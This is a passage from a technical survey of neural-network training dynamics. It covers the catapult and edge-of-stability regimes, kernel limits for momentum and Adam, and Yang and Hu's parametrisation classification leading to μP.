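$$f = \frac{u\cdot v}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2}{n}.$$

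With the loss $f^2/2$, one step gives

$$u' = u - \frac{\eta f}{\sqrt n}\,v, \qquad v' = v - \frac{\eta f}{\sqrt n}\,u ,$$

where primes mark the values after the step. Multiplying out the new inner product,

$$u'\cdot v' = u\cdot v - \frac{\eta f}{\sqrt n}\big(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2\big) + \frac{\eta^2f^2}{n}\,u\cdot v ,$$

and dividing by $\sqrt n$ gives the first equation below. Adding the new squared lengths,

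$$\|u'\|^2+\|v'\|^2 = \Big(1+\frac{\eta^2f^2}{n}\Big)\big(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2\big) - \frac{4\eta f}{\sqrt n}\,u\cdot v ,$$

and dividing by $n$ gives the second:

$$f' = f\Big(1-\eta\lambda+\frac{\eta^2f^2}{n}\Big), \qquad \lambda' = \lambda+\frac{\eta f^2}{n}\,(\eta\lambda-4).$$

Both equations are exact, and the parameters have dropped out, so the pair $(f,\lambda)$ is a closed description.

Under gradient flow, $\lambda^2-4f^2/n$ stays constant, so the output and the initial value of this quantity determine the kernel, as they did for $f=ab$. A finite step multiplies the quantity by $(1-\eta^2f^2/n)^2$, so the kernel becomes an extra state variable with its own equation.

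To first order in $\eta$, reducing $|f|$ shortens the weight vectors, which lowers the kernel. The second-order term lengthens them, and when $\eta\lambda>4$ it is the larger of the two, so the kernel grows. Each step multiplies a small output by about $1-\eta\lambda$, so the output shrinks in magnitude when $\eta\lambda<2$ and grows when $\eta\lambda>2$. Lewkowycz and colleagues therefore find three regimes, which they call lazy ($\eta<2/\lambda_0$), catapult ($2/\lambda_0<\eta<4/\lambda_0$) and divergent ($\eta>4/\lambda_0$).

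For example, take $n=10{,}000$, $f_0=1$ and $\lambda_0=2$, so that the boundaries are at $\eta=1$ and $\eta=2$. Iterating the two equations gives:

| Step | $f$ ($\eta=0.75$) | $\lambda$ | $f$ ($\eta=1.5$) | $\lambda$ | $f$ ($\eta=2.5$) | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1 | 2.00 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 16.0 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 2.00 | 15.8 | 1.99 | 111 | 3.18 |
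| 5 | −0.03 | 2.00 | −30.4 | 1.95 | 89 | 15.4 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 52.2 | 1.80 | −2,885 | 83 |
| 7 | −0.01 | 2.00 | −56.7 | 1.27 | −1.4 × 10⁷ | 4.2 × 10⁵ |
| 8 | 0.004 | 2.00 | 10.2 | 0.26 | diverges | diverges |
| 10 | 0.001 | 2.00 | 4.6 | 0.18 | | |

At $\eta=0.75$ the output changes sign at every step but halves in size, and the kernel falls by about 0.01% in total. At $\eta=1.5$ the output doubles in size at every step until the loss is about 3,000 times its initial value. The kernel then drops to about 0.15, far below $2/\eta\approx1.33$, and the output shrinks smoothly to its target. At $\eta=2.5$ the kernel and the output both grow without limit.

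### Why great width does not prevent the change

The width enters the two equations only through $f/\sqrt n$. Writing $z=f/\sqrt n$ removes it altogether:

$$z' = z\,(1-\eta\lambda+\eta^2z^2), \qquad \lambda'=\lambda+\eta z^2(\eta\lambda-4).$$

A wider network just starts with a smaller $z$, about $1/\sqrt n$. In the catapult regime, $|z|$ grows by a factor of about $|1-\eta\lambda_0|$ per step while the kernel hardly moves. Once $z$ is of order 1, so is the change in the kernel. This takes about

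$$\frac{\tfrac12\log n}{\log|1-\eta\lambda_0|}$$

steps. With $\eta=1.5$ the growth factor is 2, so a network four times as wide needs one more step and ends with nearly the same kernel. A network a million times as wide needs only about ten more.

The theorems on constant kernels remain true, because they either keep the learning rate below the threshold or fix the number of steps before taking the width $n$ to infinity. In the second case, the infinitely wide network above the threshold has a constant kernel and a growing output, and the calculation stops before the kernel would have changed. Lewkowycz and colleagues instead let the number of steps grow as $\log n$, which is long enough for the kernel to change. Adding corrections in powers of $1/n$ to the constant-kernel solution doesn't capture this change, because all the corrections become comparable in size once the output reaches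 $\sqrt n$.

### More examples, and real networks

With several training examples, the outputs and the kernel of the same linear network no longer form a closed system, as Bahri and colleagues point out. The kernel is now

$$K(x,x') = \frac{\|v\|^2\,(x\cdot x') + (ux)\cdot(ux')}{n},$$

and the next step depends on the two parts separately. One more number, $\|v\|^2$, is enough to repair the description. Subtracting its part from the kernel leaves the other part, and its own next value depends only on the outputs, the data and those two parts. Nonlinear networks generally offer no such cheap repair. Lewkowycz and colleagues use an approximation, noting that above the threshold the errors grow fastest along the kernel's top eigenvector. After a few steps the errors lie almost entirely along it, and their size and the top eigenvalue obey nearly the same two equations as before.

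They tested the three regimes on networks that the theory does not cover, including a fully connected ReLU network on handwritten digits and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. At learning rates below $2/\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ is now the top eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix divided by the number of examples, the top eigenvalue stayed constant early in training. Above $2/\lambda_0$, the loss rose for fewer than ten steps and the eigenvalue fell below $2/\eta$. ReLU networks could be trained at learning rates up to about $12/\lambda_0$, three times the upper limit in the linear model, but the paper does not derive this number.

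When Lewkowycz and colleagues trained networks for a fixed number of steps, the best test accuracy always came from learning rates above $2/\lambda_0$. That comparison favours large learning rates, since small ones may not make enough progress in the same number of steps. When they instead fixed the product of learning rate and steps, the residual network still did best above the threshold, but a convolutional network did equally well above and below it. So the catapult may help generalisation in some networks, but the lower kernel does not reliably improve accuracy.

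After the catapult, the kernel settles and the network is nearly linear again. Lewkowycz and colleagues linearised a one-hidden-layer ReLU network at step 10 instead of step 0, and this linear model matched the network's accuracy at learning rates up to about $4/\lambda_0$. The frozen-kernel formula can therefore work for the rest of training, but getting the right kernel requires first training the network through the catapult.

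### Training at the edge of stability

In the catapult regime, the curvature is too high for the learning rate from the start. It can also begin low and rise. The relevant curvature is the sharpness $S$, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss. For the square loss, this Hessian is

$$\nabla^2L = \sum_i\nabla f(x_i)\nabla f(x_i)^\top+\sum_i r_i\,\nabla^2f(x_i).$$

The first sum has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the kernel matrix, so $S$ is close to the largest kernel eigenvalue when the residuals or the network's own curvature are small.

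*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical run in which a vision transformer learns a subset of CIFAR-10 by full-batch gradient descent with $\eta=0.01$. The sharpness rises for about 2,900 steps until it reaches $2/\eta=200$. The parameters then start to jump back and forth along the top eigenvector, the loss goes up, and the sharpness suddenly drops below 200. The jumps die down, the sharpness rises again, and the cycle repeats while the loss falls over the long run. This behavior is called the edge of stability, and with one unstable direction it looks like a series of small catapults. No one has yet explained why the sharpness rises.

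The drop in sharpness comes from a third-order term. Suppose the parameters are displaced by a distance $q$ along the top eigenvector $e$ from their average position $\bar\theta$. Then

$$\nabla L(\bar\theta+qe) \approx \nabla L(\bar\theta)+q\,S\,e+\tfrac12q^2\,\nabla S(\bar\theta).$$

The second term changes sign with $q$ and averages out over the jumps, which leaves the third term, whose sign stays the same because $q^2$ is always positive. Each step therefore also lowers the sharpness, and larger jumps lower it more.

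To follow this cycle in detail, even with a single unstable direction, one needs the size of the jumps, the sharpness and the position in the remaining directions. With $k$ unstable directions, the number of interacting quantities grows as $k^2$ and the motion is often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues instead derive an equation for the averaged path, which they call a central flow. For one unstable direction, with time counted in steps, it is

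$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta\Big[\nabla L+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S\Big], \qquad \sigma^2=\frac{2\,\nabla S\cdot(-\nabla L)}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average of $q^2$. The current averaged parameters determine it, because only one value of $\sigma^2$ holds the sharpness at exactly $2/\eta$ while the loss gradient pushes the sharpness up. With several unstable directions, a covariance matrix replaces $\sigma^2$, and the current averaged parameters determine that matrix too. The averaged parameters are therefore a closed description even where gradient flow has failed.

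The outputs are not. Applying the chain rule to the central flow gives

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\eta\sum_iK_t(x,x_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x_i)}-\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla S .$$

The last term depends on how the sharpness would change if one moved the parameters to raise the output at $x$. In general, neither the outputs nor the current kernel determines this change.

The derivation of the central flow is informal, so the evidence for it is experimental. Cohen and colleagues tested six architectures on small datasets, and in most settings the flow stayed close to the real parameters long after gradient flow had moved away. It also predicted the size of the jumps. It was less accurate at very large learning rates, and tended to be less accurate with cross-entropy than with the square loss.

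Later models restore some of the detail that averaging removes. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, tracks the centre $\bar\theta$, the direction $e$ and the size $q$ of the jumps. The centre follows the average of the gradients at $\bar\theta+qe$ and $\bar\theta-qe$, the direction turns towards the top eigenvector, and the size obeys

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \Big(S(\bar\theta)-\frac2\eta\Big)\,q ,$$

with time measured so that one step lasts $\eta$. The central flow imposes the limit $S\le2/\eta$, whereas here the sharpness settles near $2/\eta$ because of the feedback between $q$ and $S$. The model also reproduces the first overshoot. If $q$ starts at exactly zero it stays there and the equations reduce to gradient flow, so the time of the first loss spike depends on a tiny initial perturbation that is invisible in the outputs.

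In *Rod Flow* (2026), Regis and Chewi treat successive parameter settings as the two ends of a moving rod, but Marion finds that their rule for the rod's length fails to capture the stabilisation at the onset. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) studies the motion near a set of minima and similarly separates it into a two-step oscillation across the set and a slow drift along it towards lower sharpness. All of these models simplify the oscillation but still require the parameters.

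According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the full-batch sharpness stays below $2/\eta$ when training uses random mini-batches. Instead, the average curvature of each mini-batch's loss along that mini-batch's own gradient reaches $2/\eta$. Andreyev and Beneventano identified this quantity in 2025.

### Momentum and the velocity of the outputs

Gradient descent with momentum replaces the gradient by a running sum of gradients:

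$$m_t=\beta m_{t-1}+\nabla L(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,m_t ,$$

where $t$ counts steps and $\beta$ is often 0.9. The optimiser now has a memory as large as the parameter list. With a frozen kernel, only its effect on the outputs matters. Let $p_t(x)=\nabla f_0(x)\cdot m_t$. Then

$$p_t(x)=\beta\,p_{t-1}(x)+\sum_iK_0(x,x_i)\,\chi_{i,t}, \qquad f_{t+1}(x)=f_t(x)-\eta\,p_t(x).$$

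The outputs alone are no longer a closed description, but the outputs and their velocities are, just as for the thrown ball.

For an error pattern with kernel eigenvalue $\lambda$ and the square loss, eliminating the velocity gives

$$r_{t+1}=(1+\beta-\eta\lambda)\,r_t-\beta\,r_{t-1}.$$

With $\beta=0.9$, a residual that was 0.1 one step ago and is zero now will be $-0.09$ at the next step. A network at rest with the same outputs would stay where it is. The recursion is stable for $\eta\lambda<2(1+\beta)$, or 3.8 with $\beta=0.9$, compared with 2 without momentum. Lewkowycz and colleagues therefore expect any catapult regime to begin at a higher learning rate, but they did not test this.

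If the kernel changes during training, tracking the velocity isn't enough, because the gradient $\nabla f_t(x)$ changes from step to step and the same memory $m_t$ then has a different effect on the outputs.

### Sign descent and a nonlinear kernel

Adam, the usual optimiser for large networks, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so even parameters with small gradients can change by sizeable amounts. Sign descent is a version of Adam without the running averages, and it moves each parameter by $\eta$ against the sign of its gradient.

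Both belong to a class that Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, call entrywise optimisers, which apply some function $Q$ to each parameter's gradient separately. For an optimiser without memory, the change in the output at $x$ is, to first order in $\eta$,

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta\,\mathcal K_Q(\chi)(x), \qquad \mathcal K_Q(\chi)(x)=\sum_k\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_k}\;Q\Big(\sum_i\chi_i\,\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial\theta_k}\Big).$$

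For ordinary gradient descent, $Q(g)=g$ and $\mathcal K_Q(\chi)$ is the NTK multiplied by the loss derivatives. For any other $Q$, the inner sum is inside a nonlinear function, so the loss derivatives don't factor out.

Two models with two parameters and two training examples show why the NTK is then insufficient. In model A, the gradients of the two outputs are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. In model B, they are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. Both have the identity matrix as their NTK, so gradient descent changes their outputs in the same way. Sign descent does not:

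| Loss derivatives $\chi$ | Model A: output changes, in units of $-\eta$ | Model B: output changes, in units of $-\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,\ 0.5)$ | $(1,\ 1)$ | $(1.41,\ 0)$ |
| $(1,\ 2)$ | $(1,\ 1)$ | $(0,\ 1.41)$ |

Rotating all the gradients together does not change the NTK, because its entries are inner products of those gradients. Sign descent treats each parameter separately, so the same rotation can change how its update affects the model's outputs. In model B, the update depends on which of the loss derivatives is larger as well as on their signs.

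With a single training example, the difficulty is milder. The sign of a product is the product of the signs, so the output at $x$ changes by $-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\chi_1)$ times

$$K_{\mathrm{sign}}(x,x_1)=\sum_k\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_k}\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{\partial f(x_1)}{\partial\theta_k}\Big),$$

which is a fixed kernel, though not the NTK. Larger batches cannot use it. In model B with $\chi=(1,0.5)$, separate steps on the two examples would change the outputs by $1.41$ each, while one step on both changes only the first. As Yang and Littwin note, sign descent on a large batch is therefore not equivalent to many small steps on single examples, as ordinary gradient descent is.

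### The kernel regime for Adam

Yang and Littwin prove that $\mathcal K_Q$ has a fixed limit at infinite width, given a suitable scaling of the weights, gradients and learning rate. In a hidden layer, the derivative of the output with respect to a weight is the product of an activation $a$ in the layer below and a sensitivity $d$ of the output to the neuron above. The sum over the layer's weights becomes an expected value,

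$$\mathbb E\Big[d(x)\,a(x)\;Q\Big(\sum_i\chi_i\,d(x_i)\,a(x_i)\Big)\Big],$$

where the activations and the sensitivities are independent of each other and keep their initial distributions throughout training. If $Q(g)=g$, only the covariances of $a$ and $d$ matter, and the expression gives that layer's part of the NTK. Otherwise, their full joint distributions across the training inputs matter.

For optimisers without memory, the outputs then obey $f_{t+1}=f_t-\eta\,\mathcal K_Q(\chi_t)$. This is a function-space description, with a fixed nonlinear map in place of a fixed matrix. The proof requires smooth functions, which excludes ReLU and the exact sign function, though Yang and Littwin expect the results to hold for ReLU. The proof also fixes the number of steps before taking the width to infinity, so it does not cover growth over $\log n$ steps.

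Adam's memory adds extra state. In the general theorem, the next update depends on the loss derivatives from every step so far. For Adam, a short calculation compresses this history. Because the output gradients are effectively frozen, the gradient of parameter $k$ at each step is $\sum_i\chi_i\,\partial f_0(x_i)/\partial\theta_k$, and its two running averages are

$$\sum_ic_i\,\frac{\partial f_0(x_i)}{\partial\theta_k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f_0(x_i)}{\partial\theta_k}\,\frac{\partial f_0(x_j)}{\partial\theta_k},$$

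where $c_i$ is the running average of $\chi_i$ and $C_{ij}$ that of $\chi_i\chi_j$. The outputs, $c$, $C$ and the step number (which Adam uses to correct its early averages) form a closed description. With 1,000 training examples, $c$ and $C$ contain about half a million numbers, however wide the network is.

Like its counterpart for gradient descent, this limit has no feature learning. The optimiser affects whether wide networks learn features by default. According to Yang and Littwin, under the standard scaling in software such as PyTorch and with the largest stable learning rate, wide networks are in the kernel regime when trained by gradient descent but in the feature-learning regime when trained by an idealised Adam.

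### Adaptive optimisers at the edge of stability

Adaptive optimisers also reach an edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues analyse RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. Larger jumps raise the squared gradients and therefore the second running average, $\nu$. A larger $\nu$ shortens the steps, so training can regain stability even if the sharpness does not fall.

In a simplified version with a single $\nu$ for all parameters, the step size $\eta/\sqrt\nu$ equals $2/S$ on average at the edge, so the parameters determine $\nu$. In RMSProp itself, many values of $\nu$ could keep training stable at the same parameters. Which one occurs depends on the training history, so one must track $\nu$ as well. In experiments, $\nu$ usually approached a value that depended only on the current parameters. A model that used this value throughout predicted training tolerably well over moderate periods,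 but less accurately than one that tracked $\nu$.

A continuous-time model that includes the optimiser's memory still fails to capture the edge of stability if it leaves out the oscillations. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) compares six optimisers with their direct continuous-time limits, which contain the running averages but no oscillations. In these limits the sharpness keeps rising past the threshold, while in real training it stays nearby. For this reason, *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) extends the rod model to Adam. The threshold is also less exact than the theory suggests. In *The Road Taken* (2026), the sharpness of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 sometimes settled away from the predicted value, by an amount that depended strongly on the optimiser.

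## Must an infinitely wide network keep its kernel fixed?

An infinitely wide network can either keep its kernel fixed or learn features, depending on its parametrisation, which is the rule for how the initial weights, layer multipliers and learning rate scale with the width $n$. Simon and colleagues attribute the difference to how fast the initial weights shrink as the width grows, and say it is now widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

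### One training step under two scalings

Take a network with one hidden layer and a one-dimensional input,

$$f(x) = m\sum_{j=1}^n v_j\,\phi(u_j x),$$

where all the weights start as independent Gaussian numbers of variance 1. NTK scaling sets the multiplier $m$ to $1/\sqrt n$ and uses a learning rate $\eta$ that does not depend on width. Mean-field scaling, which several groups proposed in 2018, sets $m$ to $1/n$ and uses the learning rate $\eta n$.

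Let $\eta_n$ be the learning rate in either case. One step on an example with input $x_0$ and loss derivative $\chi$ changes the input weights by

$$\Delta u_j = -\eta_n m\,\chi\,v_j\,\phi'(u_jx_0)\,x_0 .$$

Under NTK scaling, the factor $\eta_n m$ is $\eta/\sqrt n$, so the hidden activations change by order $1/\sqrt n$. Under mean-field scaling, the factor is $\eta$, so they change by order 1.

The outputs change by similar amounts, however. To first order, the output at $x$ changes by $-\eta_n m^2 n\,\chi\,K(x,x_0)$, where $K$ is the kernel computed earlier for one hidden layer with the multiplier $1/\sqrt n$. Since $\eta_n m^2 n$ equals $\eta$ under both scalings, both networks start with the same kernel once we include the learning rate's dependence on width. But mean-field scaling multiplies each neuron's contribution to the output by $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, so each neuron has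 to move $\sqrt n$ times as far to have the same effect.

Under mean-field scaling, the weights move too far for the first-order formula to give the full change in the output. Yang and Hu split this change into three parts: the old output weights times the change in the activations, the change in the output weights times the old activations, and the product of the two changes. The product of the changes vanishes with width under NTK scaling but stays of order 1 under mean-field scaling. Under mean-field scaling, the averages over neurons that make up the kernel also change by order 1, so the next step uses a different kernel.

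### The family of parametrisations

Yang and Hu classify the possible limits for fully connected networks with $L$ hidden layers. They write the weight matrix of layer $\ell$ as a multiplier times the trainable numbers:

$$W^\ell = n^{-a_\ell}\,w^\ell, \qquad w^\ell_{ij}\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\,n^{-2b_\ell}\big), \qquad \text{learning rate} = \eta\,n^{-c}.$$

The exponents $a_\ell$ set the layer multipliers, $b_\ell$ the initial scales and $c$ the learning rate. Adding $\theta$ to every $a_\ell$, subtracting $\theta$ from every $b_\ell$ and subtracting $2\theta$ from $c$ leaves the outputs unchanged throughout training. The initial matrices $W^\ell$ stay the same. For positive $\theta$, the smaller multiplier shrinks each update twice, once in the gradient and once when it multiplies the new weights, and the larger learning rate makes up for both.

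To find how far the hidden activations move, start with the output weights. They have order $n^{-s}$, where

$$s=\min\big(a_{L+1}+b_{L+1},\;2a_{L+1}+c\big).$$

The first expression comes from their initial values and the second from their updates, and the larger of the two contributions sets the size. The sensitivity of the output to a hidden neuron has the same order. A step changes a middle-layer matrix $W^\ell$ by $n^{-c-2a_\ell}$ times the product of this sensitivity and the activations below. When the changed matrix acts on similar activations, $n$ aligned terms add up, which contributes a factor of $n$. The activations of layer $\ell$ therefore move by order $n^{-r_\ell}$, with

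$$r_\ell = s+c-1+2a_\ell .$$

For the first layer, $r_1=s+c+2a_1$, because the input dimension is fixed and so contributes no factor of $n$. The exponent $r$ is the smallest of $r_1,\dots,r_L$, and the last hidden layer's activations change by order $n^{-r}$.

A parametrisation is stable if the hidden activations start at order 1 and neither they nor the outputs grow without limit as the width grows, after any fixed number of steps. This requires:

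- $a_1+b_1=0$, $a_\ell+b_\ell=\tfrac12$ for the middle layers, and $a_{L+1}+b_{L+1}\ge\tfrac12$, so that signals have a moderate size at the start;
- $r\ge0$, so that training does not blow up the activations;
- $2a_{L+1}+c\ge1$ and $a_{L+1}+b_{L+1}+r\ge1$, so that training does not blow up the output.

A stable parametrisation is trivial if the function never changes in the limit. It is nontrivial when at least one of the last two inequalities is an equality.

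### The Dynamical Dichotomy theorem

Yang and Hu say that a parametrisation admits feature learning if the last hidden layer's activations move by order 1 for some choice of data, loss, learning rate and training time. They say that it is in the kernel regime if there is one fixed kernel $K$ such that, for every such choice, the limiting outputs follow

$$f_{t+1}(x) = f_t(x)-\eta\,K(x,x_t)\,\chi_t ,$$

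where $x_t$ is the training input at step $t$ and $\chi_t$ the loss derivative there. Their Dynamical Dichotomy theorem states that every stable, nontrivial parametrisation in the family does exactly one of the two. It learns features if $r=0$ and follows kernel gradient descent if $r>0$.

The kernel regime is defined by how the outputs change and feature learning by how the activations change, so the theorem is not true by definition alone. For $r>0$, the proof shows that the activations keep their initial distributions in the limit, so every step changes the outputs linearly and with the same coefficients. For $r=0$, Yang and Hu consider a single step with a small learning rate $\eta$. In the kernel regime, the change in the output would be exactly proportional to $\eta$. They calculate the derivatives of this change with respect to $\eta$ at $\eta=0$ and find that the second is zero but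 the third is not, so the network is not in the kernel regime.

In a network with tanh neurons, the input to each neuron moves in proportion to the learning rate $\eta$, but tanh is bounded, so the change in the activations cannot stay proportional to $\eta$ as $\eta$ grows. Under NTK scaling, the inputs in a network of width $n$ move only by an amount on the order of $1/\sqrt n$, and tanh is approximately linear over that distance.

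The classification assumes that the activation function is tanh or a sufficiently sharp smooth version of ReLU. Yang and Hu expect it to hold more widely, but not for every function. Linear networks are an exception because their features can change while the kernel stays fixed, a combination the theorem rules out for the functions it covers. If the mean-field network has $\phi(z)=z$ and only the input weights are trained, each $u_j$ moves by order 1, so the features change. But the output follows kernel descent with $K(x,x')=x\,x'\cdot\frac1n\sum_jv_j^2$, which is constant because the $v_j$ are not trained.

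The theorem also holds the number of training steps fixed as the width goes to infinity, so the catapult does not contradict it. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) cites a similar dichotomy by Yang and Littwin for Adam and optimisers like it. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) credits Golikov with an earlier classification, from 2020, that covers networks with one hidden layer. Yang and Hu object that Golikov's proof estimates the gradients of different weight matrices from different inputs, which ordinary training does not do.

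"Feature learning" here requires only that the activations change, not that they become more useful. Yang and Hu's evidence that they do become more useful comes from pretraining experiments. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) tries to narrow the claim that networks under NTK scaling learn no features, and describes Yang and Hu's comparison as limited to linear networks with one hidden layer. That description fits one of their worked examples, but their theorem covers nonlinear networks of any depth.

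### From the standard parametrisation to μP

The standard parametrisation, the default in common software, has no layer multipliers. Weights after the first layer start at about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, where $n$ is the width. Suppose we train the middle matrix of a network with two hidden layers at the learning rate $\eta n^{-c}$. Yang and Hu find that one step changes the output by order $n^{1-c}$, so stability requires $c=1$, a learning rate of order $1/n$. The second layer's activations then move by only $1/\sqrt n$, and the limit is a kernel regime.

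Real networks with the standard parametrisation may still learn features, because $1/\sqrt n$ is not zero at finite width and practitioners do not necessarily reduce the learning rate as the theory requires. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025) states the failure specifically for the square loss.

Yang and Hu repair the standard parametrisation in two steps. They first divide the output by $\sqrt n$ and use a learning rate of order 1. The output weights then have an effective size of $1/n$, and one step changes both the output and the second layer's activations by order 1. The first layer still moves by only about $1/n$, because its input has a fixed dimension and there is no sum over $n$ terms to enlarge the update. They therefore set $a_1=-\tfrac12$ and $b_1=\tfrac12$, which leaves the initial first-layer matrix unchanged but makes its updates $n$ times larger.

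The result is the maximal update parametrisation, or μP:

$$a_1=-\tfrac12,\qquad a_2=\dots=a_L=0,\qquad a_{L+1}=\tfrac12,\qquad b_\ell=\tfrac12\ \text{for all layers},\qquad c=0 .$$

In μP, every $r_\ell$ is zero, so the updates to each hidden layer change its activations by order 1. The initial output weights and their updates both contribute to the change in the output. Yang and Hu prove that μP is the only stable parametrisation in the family with these properties, apart from equivalent choices of the exponents.

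| | Standard, learning rate $\eta/n$ | NTK | Mean-field, one hidden layer | μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_\ell$ (first, middle, output) | $0,\ 0,\ 0$ | $0,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac12$ | $0,\ \text{none},\ 1$ | $-\tfrac12,\ 0,\ \tfrac12$ |
| $b_\ell$ (first, middle, output) | $0,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac12$ | $0,\ 0,\ 0$ | $0,\ \text{none},\ 0$ | $\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac12$ |
| $c$ | 1 | 0 | $-1$ | 0 |
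| $r$ | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12$ | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the initial output | 1 | 1 | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Infinite-width limit | Fixed kernel | Fixed kernel | Feature learning | Feature learning |

(The standard column assumes at least two hidden layers. With one, $r$ is $\tfrac32$ and only the output weights affect the limit.)

For one hidden layer, mean-field scaling and μP are equivalent, as setting $\theta=-\tfrac12$ in the rule above shows, but they differ in deeper networks. If the middle weights start as independent random numbers of size $1/n$, as in some deep mean-field proposals, the terms in each neuron's sum largely cancel and the signal vanishes from layer to layer. Yang and Hu show that with more than two hidden layers the function then stays at its initial value. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) likewise describes standard mean-field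 scalings as degenerate in deep networks. μP avoids this by starting the middle weights at size $1/\sqrt n$.

Yang and Hu tested the predicted learning rates on a ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with the square loss. The largest usable learning rate fell as $1/n$ under the standard parametrisation and stayed constant under μP. If the best learning rate also stays constant as width grows, developers can tune a small model and reuse its settings in a large one. This is now the main practical use of μP. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reports that a width of about 500 is often enough for the small model, but that the transferred settings are sometimes not the best ones for the large model.

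### Between the two regimes

μP also follows from a short list of requirements. Halverson asks that the inputs to the hidden neurons start at order 1, and that both they and the output change at a rate that does not depend on width. If one divides the output of a network by $n^d$ and adjusts the learning rate to keep the output changing at that rate, the hidden layers meet the requirement only when $d=\tfrac12$. NTK scaling corresponds to $d=0$.

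Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, counts nine quantities to set in a linear network with three layers of weights: each layer's initial size, its gradient multiplier, and how far its output moves in a step. The network must learn at a rate that doesn't depend on width, every layer's movement must help lower the loss, and no layer can be effectively frozen. These requirements leave three free choices. Fixing the initial size of the two hidden layers leaves only one, how far the hidden activations move, which Karkada calls richness.

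In Yang and Hu's terms, this choice is an exponent $r$ between 0 (μP) and $\tfrac12$ (NTK). The hidden activations move by about $n^{-r}$ and the initial output has a size of about $n^{r-1/2}$. For a network with 10,000 neurons per layer, ignoring constants, this gives:

| $r$ | Movement of the hidden activations | Size of the initial output |
|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12$ | 0.01 | 1 |
| $\tfrac14$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
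| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

At finite width, training changes smoothly as $r$ varies, but at infinite width every $r$ above zero gives a fixed kernel and the behaviour changes abruptly at $r=0$. The two regimes are therefore sharply divided only in the infinite-width limit, and a real network can lie anywhere between them.

### Does feature learning rule out a function-space description?

In the kernel regime, the network's current outputs determine its next ones, given the data, the loss and the learning rate. Yang and Hu remark that this cannot be true of feature-learning limits, so their theorem "at least informally" also separates the limits that can be described in function space alone from those that cannot.

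The argument compares two infinitely wide ReLU networks that both compute zero for every input. One is freshly initialised under μP, which makes its initial output zero, and a typical training step changes its function. In the other, earlier training has pushed every ReLU into the region where its output and slope are both zero, so all the gradients are zero and no training step can change the function. The two networks have the same current outputs, loss, learning rate and next example, but their outputs differ after the next training step.

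If both networks can occur, one such pair is enough to refute a rule that predicts the next outputs from the current ones alone. But Yang and Hu only suggest that suitable inputs and a very large learning rate would switch off every neuron. They do not construct a training sequence that does so. In a network with one hidden layer and no offsets, the neurons cannot all be off everywhere, because a neuron that is off at $x$ is on at $-x$ (unless its input is exactly zero). A second hidden layer can be off everywhere if its incoming weights are all negative, because the activations it receives are never negative. The theorem itself also assumes tanh or a smoothed ReLU, neither of which ever switches off completely.

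A less extreme example avoids these difficulties. Take the linear mean-field network, $f(x)=\frac1n\sum_jv_ju_jx$, and train both layers on the input 1. Let $f$ be the output there and $q=\frac1n\sum_j(u_j^2+v_j^2)$, which is the kernel with the learning rate's factor of $n$ included. One step gives

$$f' = f-\eta\chi\,q+\eta^2\chi^2f, \qquad q' = (1+\eta^2\chi^2)\,q-4\eta\chi f ,$$

where primes again mark the values after the step. At infinite width, $f$ starts at 0 and $q$ at 2. Yang and Hu derive the same limit in other variables. With a target of 0, these are also the equations of the catapult model, with the output itself in place of $f/\sqrt n$, so the kernel changes at once and not after $\log n$ steps.

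Use the square loss with $\eta=0.5$, and train for one step on the target 1 and then for one step on the target 0:

| | $f$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 |
| After the step on target 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| After the step on target 0 | 0 | 1.125 |

The network again computes zero everywhere, but its kernel has fallen by nearly half. Another training step toward the target 1 would raise its output to 0.56, whereas the same step would raise a newly initialized network's output to 1. So in this limit, the current outputs alone do not determine how training with finite steps will proceed, even when no neuron is dead.

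Under gradient flow, by contrast, a function-space description of the same network works, even though the hidden activations move by order 1. As in the catapult model, $q^2-4f^2$ stays constant, here at 4, so the current output determines the kernel. This example does not contradict the theorem, whose assumptions exclude linear networks, but it shows that feature learning alone does not rule out a function-space description.

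Yang and Hu prove that no single fixed kernel can describe a feature-learning limit for all training data. The stronger claim, that no rule can determine how the outputs evolve from the outputs alone, is plausible for nonlinear networks but remains informal. Zhang and colleagues note that existing closed equations for a changing kernel rely on a chosen limit, an assumed form of the solution or an enlarged state, and the linear example needs both a limit and a special architecture.

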